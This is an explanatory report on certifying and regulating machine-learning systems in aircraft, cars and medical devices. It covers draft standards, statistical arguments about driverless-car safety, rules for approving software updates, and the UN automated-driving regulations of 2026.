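Aviation bodies have been working on a replacement method since 2019, when EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International formed a joint committee. The committee began by analyzing the gaps in the existing standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) presents that analysis and lists the concerns a future standard must address, but manufacturers can't use it as a means of compliance.

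The future standard, ARP6983 (which EUROCAE calls ED-324), is late. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the publication target was June 2026, according to slides the committee showed at an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's annual report from that month (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

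The draft treats a trained model and the data processing around it as one unit, called a machine learning constituent, with its own development process. Developers write requirements for the unit, including the performance it must reach. They set quality criteria for the data and divide it into sets for training, tuning and final tests. After training, they verify both the data and the model, then show that the model keeps its performance when moved to the aircraft's computer. From there, DO-178C applies to the software as before. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. The new process adds a second V for learning, so the committee calls it W-shaped.

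This would subject the pedestrian detector's labelled images to the kind of scrutiny that requirements now get. Somebody would have to specify how many wheelchair users the data must contain and check that they are there. It wouldn't produce a complete definition of a pedestrian. The committee's slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of error, so the assessor would still have to decide how many missed pedestrians are tolerable.

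The first edition covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, which excludes learning in operation. It applies only up to level C, so developers can't use it if the safety assessment gives a stricter level. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has to wait for a second edition, and EUROCAE doesn't expect the preliminary gap analysis on it until June 2027.

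The limit to level C matters most for autonomy. A camera system that lands an aircraft with no pilot on board could kill everyone in it by mistaking a road for the runway, so it would normally belong in level A, which the standard does not cover. The standard will be useful first for functions that advise a pilot or that a pilot can correct.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published concept papers since 2021, ahead of the standard, to show applicants what evidence it is likely to expect. Issue 02 (March 2024) distinguishes AI that assists a human (level 1), AI that works in a team with a human (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3), and gives guidance for the first two. These levels measure how much authority the AI has and are separate from levels A to E, which measure how much harm a failure could do.

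The paper also limits what EASA will accept at first. Models trained on labelled data are not accepted at level A or B, and models trained on unlabelled data are accepted only at level D. Air traffic control software has its own scales, on which EASA's limits are stricter than the draft standard's. A developer could therefore follow the draft standard for some ground systems and find that EASA does not yet accept the result.

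EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts), and level 3, which includes operations where the human user is remote or absent. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself mean that aircraft may learn in flight, because developers can train the model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before release.

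Binding rules are further behind. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal with general requirements for AI at levels 1 and 2. The proposal covers learning from both labelled and unlabelled data, and EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning and generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

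### New documents for cars and other machines

Carmakers can already use ISO 26262 for hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. The detector that missed wheelchair users outside the hospital had not malfunctioned in this sense, because every part of it worked as designed. For such cases, in which a function works as intended but isn't good enough for the situation, carmakers can use ISO 21448, published in 2022. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

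Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and they test to find unknown ones. The standard drops the assumption that engineers can list every hazard beforehand, but the developer must then argue that undiscovered hazards are rare enough, which is hard to prove. ISO 21448 leaves malfunctions to ISO 26262, does not cover cyberattacks, and discusses machine learning only in an annex.

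ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It adapts the other two standards to trained components, with guidance on data, training, testing and monitoring in service, and it calls for a safety case for the component. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full ISO standard, and ISO must review it within three years. Its guidance runs from training through release to monitored use, so it offers little help to a developer whose model would keep changing between releases.

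For machinery and other sectors that rely on IEC 61508, the closest document to a safety standard for AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. It distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can handle as they stand, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which nobody yet has adequate methods. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting TS 22440, a specification that would set some.

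### Two approaches that may have to coexist

In aviation, progress also depends on whether the American and European authorities, the FAA and EASA, will accept the same evidence. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, compared the two authorities in a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum. They call EASA's approach top-down because it writes general guidance before approving the first applications. The FAA works from the bottom up, learning from individual projects before setting general standards.

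One of the FAA's early projects was a small neural network from Collins that suggests economical cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision and a bad suggestion does little harm. The FAA agreed on a way for Collins to show compliance, but did not relax the usual requirements because the network was only a part of a larger program. The agency also distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI, and will at first approve only models that stay fixed after release.

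EASA is mainly concerned that ARP6983 won't be ready in time to support the new European rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and covers too little about evaluating the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

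The FAA's objection resembles the old complaint about DO-178C, that a tidy process does not guarantee a safe program. The objection is stronger for networks, because developers can measure a finished model's error statistically but can't inspect its logic. But the measurement is only as good as the test data, as the hospital example shows, and an assessor can judge that data only by examining how it was collected and labelled. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) makes the related point that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. An assessor therefore needs evidence about both the finished model's error and the data and process that produced the model.

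Bezzecchi and colleagues would prefer a single standard that both authorities accept, as they accept DO-178C now. They consider coexistence because full agreement will take time. Until then, a manufacturer may have to certify the same network twice, which could cost too much to be economic. To limit duplication, they suggest that the authorities run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings wherever their existing safety agreement allows it. Manufacturers could also build learning components as separate modules that meet whichever requirement is stricter. All three authors work for companies that would bear the cost of certifying twice, so they have an interest in stressing it. Even full agreement on the draft would leave levels A and B without a method, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for them.

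## What happens to an approval when the software changes?

An approval is based on evidence about one version of a system. For a driverless car, the most direct evidence of safety is distance driven without serious harm. This evidence accumulates so slowly that the manufacturer normally changes the software before there is enough.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of causing a death in every mile it drives. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, it must drive so far that a car with a rate of exactly p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, as in the detector test with 30,000 pedestrians. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1/20 and solving for n gives

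n = ln(20) / p, or roughly 3 / p.

In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test-driving was a practical way to assess the safety of autonomous vehicles. Its benchmark was the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing ln(20), about 2.996, by the benchmark rate.

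The benchmark has barely changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency, puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles, because it takes more driving to show that a machine is as safe as human drivers when those drivers are safer.

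A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need about 69 weeks to cover the required 275 million miles. If the company releases new software every six weeks, it will have released 11 new versions by then, and each version will drive only 24 million miles before the next one replaces it. Driving 24 million miles without a death supports a claim of fewer than 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than 11 times the human rate. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

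Evidence about less serious harm accumulates much faster. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, and the fleet drives that far in a week. But human drivers would average three injuries over that distance, so only a much safer fleet is likely to pass.

### When old miles still count

The company would like to add up the miles from all 12 versions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors often either reuse the old evidence in full or discard it. Reusing it all can make them overconfident, and discarding it wastes information that cost a lot to collect.

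Engineers usually begin with change-impact analysis, which traces what a change could affect. If an update alters only the wording on the passenger's screen, and the screen cannot send commands to the brakes, there is little reason to doubt the old braking evidence. The traceability links in conventional software make this analysis fairly easy. Retraining a pedestrian detector, however, may change all of its weights. In that case, the analysis can still show which other components receive the detector's output, but it can't identify a part of the network that stayed the same.

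The next step is regression testing, in which engineers rerun the old tests on the new version to check that nothing has got worse. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the retrained one misses 80. The average has improved, but 30 of those 80 may be people whom the old detector found. If most of them use wheelchairs, the update has made the car more dangerous for wheelchair users. Engineers can also replay recorded drives, but the recorded traffic does not react to what the new software does. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, engineers cannot tell from the recording whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

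### Partial credit for old evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor give partial weight to old evidence. Its developers include Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako, Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a complete probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that she can defend, then takes the most pessimistic answer that any distribution fitting those beliefs would give.

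*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to RAND's problem. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident, from the design and earlier verification, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. She needs 69 million clean miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human. If she starts with 10% confidence, she needs 476 million, well above RAND's figure.

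They also proved a theorem about what happens when a new version replaces an old one. It uses these quantities:

- p is the death rate per mile that the new version must not exceed.
- ε is the stricter rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's confidence that the old version achieved it.
- φ is her confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.
- q is the lowest rate that any car could achieve, given that tyres and engines can fail.
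- a and b are the miles that the old and new versions have driven without a death.

If φ is greater than 1 − θ, her confidence that the new version meets the limit p is at least G / (G + B + W), where

G = (θ + φ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(a + b)

B = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(a + b)

W = (1 − φ) × (1 − q)^a × (1 − p)^b

Each term stands for one possibility. In G both versions meet the engineers' goal, and in B both are slightly too dangerous. In W the old version was almost perfect, but the update made the car slightly too dangerous. Clean miles on the old version are evidence against B, because a car that dangerous would probably have killed someone, but not against W, because an almost perfect car would also have had a clean record. Only clean miles on the new version are evidence against W.

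The table shows the results for an old version that has driven 69 million clean miles, with θ at 90%, ε at one hundredth of the human rate and p at the human rate. The fleet again drives 4 million miles a week.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Confidence in the new version before it has driven at all | Clean miles it needs to reach 95% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | none | none |
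| 99% | 94% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 74% | 177 million | 44 weeks |

Zhao and colleagues give about 170 million for the last case, apparently read from a graph; the formula gives 177 million. Both figures are far higher than the 69 million the old version needed, because the assessor strongly believed that the old version met the engineers' goal but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse.

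The requirement therefore depends mainly on the value assumed for φ, the confidence that the update did no harm. If φ is 80%, no amount of driving on the old version can bring the requirement below about 161 million miles. Very long records even raise it. After 10 billion clean miles on the old version, the new one would need about 258 million, because such a record makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect and that the update made it worse.

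It is hard to justify 99% confidence in a retrained network. By the formula at the start, justifying it from a track record alone would require about 300 consecutive updates, all known to have done no harm. At one update every six weeks, that would take almost 35 years. In practice the confidence has to come from regression tests and from parts of the design that the update does not change, such as a simple emergency braking system that does not depend on the network.

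Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues get a more encouraging result in an easier case, where the software stays fixed and the car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. But even after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, confidence that the car meets the modest target of one failure per 1,000 scenarios is only about 90%. They leave extending the framework to software changes to future work.

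A company can also limit the potential harm from an update while gathering evidence about it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method from Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". The company might install an update in 50 cars first. If those cars drive safely, that supports a cautious prediction about the next few weeks, which may justify extending the update to 500 cars, and so on. This exposes fewer people to the update while there is little evidence about it, but doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to support a claim about deaths.

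### Updates to approved cars: UN Regulation 156

Since statistics can't vindicate each release, some authorities have turned to approving the way in which a manufacturer makes changes. In countries that require type approval, the main rule for cars is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN agency that hosts the vehicle forum. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer sets up a software update management system, a set of procedures for checking, recording and delivering updates. An authority assesses it and issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years, according to slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021).
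2. The manufacturer applies for approval of a vehicle type, using the certificate and a representative vehicle. It must show, among other things, that the car protects updates from tampering and that nobody can drive the car during an update that would make driving unsafe.
3. Before each update, the manufacturer checks whether it would change entries in the approval documents, make earlier test results inapplicable or alter functions in a way that affects the approval. It records the answers, along with the purpose of the update and confirmation that the new software passed its tests.
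4. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can install the update without asking.

An inspector also needs to know which software a car is running. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes an identification number for this purpose. The manufacturer assigns a separate number for each UN regulation that the software helps to satisfy, so the steering software and the braking software have different numbers.

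If a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector, it will probably have to go back to the authority, because the braking tests in the approval file used the old detector. A new colour scheme for the map would not need approval. For changes between these extremes, the manufacturer first judges whether approval is needed, and the authority relies on its audit of the procedures and on the records. Regulation 156 leaves standards for how well the new software must drive to the regulations on braking, steering and automated driving.

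Five years after the regulation came into force, its administrators are still settling some basic matters. A November 2025 plan, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes a numbering system for approvals that change through updates and a review of how updates affect existing approvals. Type approval law deals mainly with new cars, but most updates go to cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that these updates also depend on national registration laws, which differ between countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add update provisions to 13 regulations. Manufacturers could then get separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones.

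Under American self-certification, an update needs no prior approval, though the authority can order a recall if the updated car breaks the rules.

### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further and approves specific changes before the manufacturer makes them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency normally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Without advance approval, a significant change generally requires a new submission, even if the manufacturer is only retraining the same model on more data.

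A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer submit such changes with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan have three parts. A description lists the planned changes. A protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against thresholds fixed in advance and release it. An impact assessment sets out the risks and benefits of the changes and how the tests control those risks.

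If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol. If a candidate model fails for a reason related to the change, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the model. Releasing it anyway would generally put the device on the market illegally, and the FDA could seize it or go to court.

The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that it cover only a limited number of specific changes. The agency will consider plans under which software updates itself or adapts differently to each hospital. In principle, a device could then keep learning in use, as long as the manufacturer can state the limits and tests beforehand.

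### Retraining a patient monitor

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The guidance leaves the thresholds blank, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose the original model detects 920 of 1,000 emergencies in a test set, a sensitivity of 92%. The plan requires a statistically significant fall in false alarms and a 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity that stays above −3 percentage points. Statisticians call the second requirement a non-inferiority test, because the new model may be slightly worse but not by more than a stated margin.

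The first retrained model gives fewer false alarms and detects 915 emergencies. It misses 25 that the original detected and detects 20 that the original missed. Sensitivity falls by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.8. The model passes, and the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells the hospitals and releases it.

Another candidate gives even fewer false alarms but detects only 900 emergencies, missing 40 that the original caught and catching 20 that it missed. The fall of 2 points is within the 3-point limit, but the interval runs from −3.5 to −0.5, so a loss of more than 3 points remains plausible. The model therefore fails, and the manufacturer may not release it.

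Then the engineers discover that a retrained model can predict instability before it begins. This may be the most valuable improvement, but the plan covers only detection and contains no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer must make a new submission before selling the device for that purpose. It would probably also need one if it made a planned change using a method the plan didn't describe. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard to determine the right answers, so the plan no longer covers the change.

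Whether an update passes a non-inferiority test depends heavily on the margin, which is how much worse the new version is allowed to be. Fibresolve helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared its second version with the authorised one on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the authorised version, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the new version easily passed the non-inferiority test.

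The margin in that test was 10 points. Only 83 of the patients had the disease, and the old version found 34 of them, so a 10-point loss would have meant missing about eight more. The plan also required the new version to meet the original's overall targets, which limits how much worse a wide margin would let it be. The update used new data and added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. At least one of the researchers works for the manufacturer.

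### How many devices have a plan?

Few AI devices have predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two studies must have differed in what they counted or how they counted it.

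Poor records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers the period up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans. For nine of them, the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so use of the plans is growing. None of the public summaries specified how far performance would have to fall before the manufacturer retrained the model.

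Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change, and how to test those changes, before it has much experience with the product in use.

### "Substantial modification" in EU law

European product laws define which changes are serious enough to require a new assessment, but their definitions differ.

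Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

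This resembles the FDA's plan, but it may get weaker outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews every plan, whereas the AI Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems, so no independent body has to review the planned changes beforehand. The Act requires the provider to describe the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but it doesn't set thresholds like those for the patient monitor. Those duties have been postponed, so nobody yet knows how detailed the description will have to be.

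Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Suppose a warehouse installs software that doubles the speed of its pallet robots. With the same brakes, their stopping distance roughly quadruples. If the warehouse then has to add scanners and connect them to the safety controls, it has made a substantial modification and takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer.

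This definition fits retrained software less well. If a retrained detector misses more people, the risk has increased, but the natural remedy is to train it again or restore the old version. It is doubtful that either counts as adding a protective device.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses "substantial modification" only for changes to clinical investigations. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products, examines the design of each device in the higher risk classes. The manufacturer must later get that body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The regulation has no express counterpart to the FDA's plans.

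| Law | What an outside body examines beforehand | What triggers a new approval or assessment |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | the update procedures and the vehicle type | an update that affects an existing approval |
| FDA change control plan | each planned change, its tests and its thresholds | a significant change that is outside the plan or departs from its protocol |
| EU AI Act | the planned changes, if an outside body does the assessment | an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose |
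| EU Machinery Regulation | the original machine, in the higher-risk categories | an unplanned change that adds risk and calls for certain protective measures |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | the design, for higher-risk devices | a change that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use |

Under all these laws, the party making a change is the first to classify it. A manufacturer that wants to avoid delay has a reason to choose the less demanding category, and the authority may not discover a misclassification until something goes wrong.

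### Can small changes add up?

Approving changes one at a time can allow many acceptable steps to add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose the manufacturer of the patient monitor compared each new model only with the one before it. Ten updates could each pass while lowering sensitivity by one percentage point. The monitor would then detect 82% of emergencies instead of 92%, although no one had approved a ten-point drop.

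The FDA's guidance addresses this by having each new version tested against both the original and the most recent one. With a 3-point margin measured from the original, the monitor could decline by no more than 3 points in total, however many updates it received. When a device reaches the market by comparison with an existing one, the law also requires the manufacturer to compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. This keeps a rival's gradual decline from becoming the new norm.

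These replies work only for what the protocol measures. Sensitivity can keep falling for a small group of patients while the overall figure barely changes, as with the wheelchair users. Repeated testing also raises the chance that an unacceptable model will pass. If a test wrongly passes one unacceptable model in 20, and the results are independent, it has about a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 such models. A manufacturer that retrains often and releases whatever passes will eventually release a bad model, unless it uses fresh test data or stricter thresholds.

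The baseline for judging a change can also move. Once the FDA has cleared a changed device in a later submission, other manufacturers may use that version for comparison. The agency asks for a summary of the earlier changes in that submission but doesn't intend to review again whether each one was adequate. Under UN Regulation 156, the manufacturer compares an update with the approval documents and test results, so the baseline stays fixed until an extension replaces them. The EU definitions refer to a single change and don't specify how to treat a series of small ones, though a regulator could reasonably compare the current product with the one originally assessed.

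In-service monitoring could catch a decline that the tests miss, but existing reporting systems mainly collect reports of individual incidents. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that changes over time, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation, because such degradation is not a reportable event. Counting deaths would do little to reveal a gradual decline in driverless cars. If each of ten updates made a car 10% more dangerous, it would end up 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. But at the human death rate, each version in the fleet described earlier would cause only about a quarter of a death on average before the next one replaced it. To notice the trend, the company would have to track more frequent events, such as hard braking and minor collisions, and keep running the original version on the same test scenes.

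## What happens when one system must satisfy several countries?

A software update that needs no prior approval in the United States may need approval in Germany. A company that runs the same driverless taxi in both countries has to plan every release around two sets of rules. The requirements that apply before the first car goes on sale also differ. Two treaties managed by the UN's vehicle forum in Geneva narrow the differences.

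### The 1958 and 1998 Agreements

Countries in the 1958 Agreement write common UN regulations and recognise the type approvals that other members grant under them. If the German authority approves a headlamp, the lamp is marked E1, where 1 stands for Germany, and Japan must accept it without retesting it. Each country chooses which regulations to apply and has to accept approvals only under those. The Agreement has 62 parties, according to The Straits Times.

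The 1998 Agreement creates global technical regulations (GTRs), which contain requirements and tests but no system of approvals. Voting for a GTR does not change a country's law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should then start its own process to put some or all of the GTR into national law. A party that decides it can't must tell the forum why in writing. Sidley notes that parties may also keep stricter rules.

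The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement. To join the 1958 Agreement, it would have to accept foreign approvals, but American law makes each manufacturer responsible for meeting American standards. A smaller obstacle is that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA issues no approvals for other countries to recognise. That alone wouldn't rule out membership, because Australia is a party and issues no type approvals either, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. China and Canada are also outside the 1958 Agreement. The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both.

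### What the parties agreed in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the forum voted on the same driverless rules twice, once under each treaty. More than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement voted, all in favour of UN Regulation 185. Thirteen parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for the parallel text, now GTR No. 26. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance, which a human must supervise.

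The vote established the GTR, but the GTR does not bind a country until that country carries it into national law. For Regulation 185, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object in a treaty notice dated 30 July. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 62) object. UN News had expected entry into force to take about a month. A country is exempt from the regulation if it objects or gives notice that it will not apply it yet.

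Both texts require an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human and to pose no unreasonable risk. They set few numerical criteria for judging this and rely instead on several kinds of evidence from the manufacturer.

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from early design until the cars leave service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. An auditor might pick one near miss from the records and ask who investigated it, what they changed and whether anyone tested the change.

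The company must also test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that the simulation is credible. For example, a company relying on 100,000 simulated emergency stops might repeat a sample of them on a wet track and compare the stopping distances. The draft GTR also covered the qualifications of people who work on the simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, thought this was too prescriptive.

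The results go into a safety case. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority examines it and can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests before approving the vehicle. The GTR has to work in countries with no such authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists a late change in which the drafters replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph.

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety problems. In the draft, reportable events included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance objects that someone who visits a pharmacy for a bandage might count as injured, and that a light knock can break a sensor and leave the car undrivable.

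Each car must also carry a data recorder. UN recommendations, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, call for a time-stamped entry whenever the system starts, stops, leaves its operational design domain or begins a fallback response. The recorder should also save sensor information and the car's movements around the time of a collision.

### Why there are few pass/fail tests

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Fixed tests suit narrow functions such as automated lane keeping. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule on that function, at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, according to a text on the industry information service MarkLines. Its drafters could specify useful tests because they had so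 few situations to consider.

Regulation 185 has to cover both city taxis and motorway lorries. A list of tests for both would be very long and would still omit situations nobody had thought of. Developers could also train a network on the published test scenes until it passed, and the pass would then be little evidence of how it handles other scenes.

The lack of thresholds causes a legal problem in the United States, where federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective so that a company can determine for itself whether it complies. The Alliance complains that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver, and that the draft forbids the system to cause any collisions even though sensors can become obscured and a car needs some distance to stop. The German authority can settle such questions before it approves a car, but an American manufacturer certifies its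 own cars and may learn NHTSA's view only when the agency opens an investigation. The Alliance still supported the GTR, and hopes that countries in the two treaties will eventually recognise some of each other's assessments.

UN experts are writing guidance on how to apply both texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed passage under which manufacturers would be asked to explain how they define a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. The passage does not favor any one method. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 should take effect, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

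### Older rules that assume a driver

A car approved under Regulation 185 must still meet the other UN regulations, such as those on brakes, seats and lamps, and many of these were written for cars with a person behind a steering wheel. UN Regulation 12, for example, limits how badly the steering column may injure the driver in a crash, which can't be tested on a car with no steering column.

The expert groups reviewing these regulations had expected delays, but the forum kept to its June deadline, and the groups had 93 proposed amendments by March 2026. In crash safety alone, GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments to 18 regulations, including those on seat belts, side impacts and pedestrian protection. The rules for light four-wheeled vehicles are further behind. The motorcycle industry's association, whose members make these vehicles, told the forum that no such vehicles were automated yet and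 that it saw no urgency.

The United States is revising its own standards separately. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), many of them were written for the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. NHTSA's slide deck *“Driver-Out” Readiness* lists the rule on occupant protection as finished and those on gear displays, windscreens, lamps and warning lights as in progress. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) proposed to drop the gear display for automated vehicles without manual controls, since nobody on board would need it. Until such changes are final, a car that meets every amended UN regulation may still fail to meet an American standard.

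### What each country still decides

Suppose the German authority approves the driverless taxi under Regulation 185. If France applies the regulation, it must accept that approval, and the company can sell the car there. The company may still need French permission to carry passengers. The table shows who decides in four places.

| Place | Before the vehicle goes on sale | Before it runs as a driverless taxi |
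|---|---|---|
| EU | a national authority grants type approval, which other member states accept | member states set the conditions, often with a say for local authorities |
| United States | the manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself; NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall | states decide, and some require permits |
| United Kingdom | an authority approves the vehicle, and the government must also authorise it as self-driving | the government licenses the operator and issues permits for passenger services |
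| China | the industry ministry admits the model to the market | city authorities grant permits |

The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but member states can still regulate where and how these vehicles operate. A 2021 German law, for example, requires official approval of the operating area and a human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely.

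In the United States, Sidley thinks the federal government "almost certainly will not" turn the UN text into binding rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and plans to add chapters on safety cases and on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the states' differing rules with a clearer federal framework. For now, a robotaxi company in California needs permits from two state agencies, one for the driverless cars and one for carrying passengers. California can still restrict a company after it gets its permits, and in November 2026 the state barred the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways.

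The United Kingdom helped write the UN rules and will probably use them for technical approval. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, explains that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate British requirements for authorisation, operator licensing and vehicles in use. The government still has to write much of the detail.

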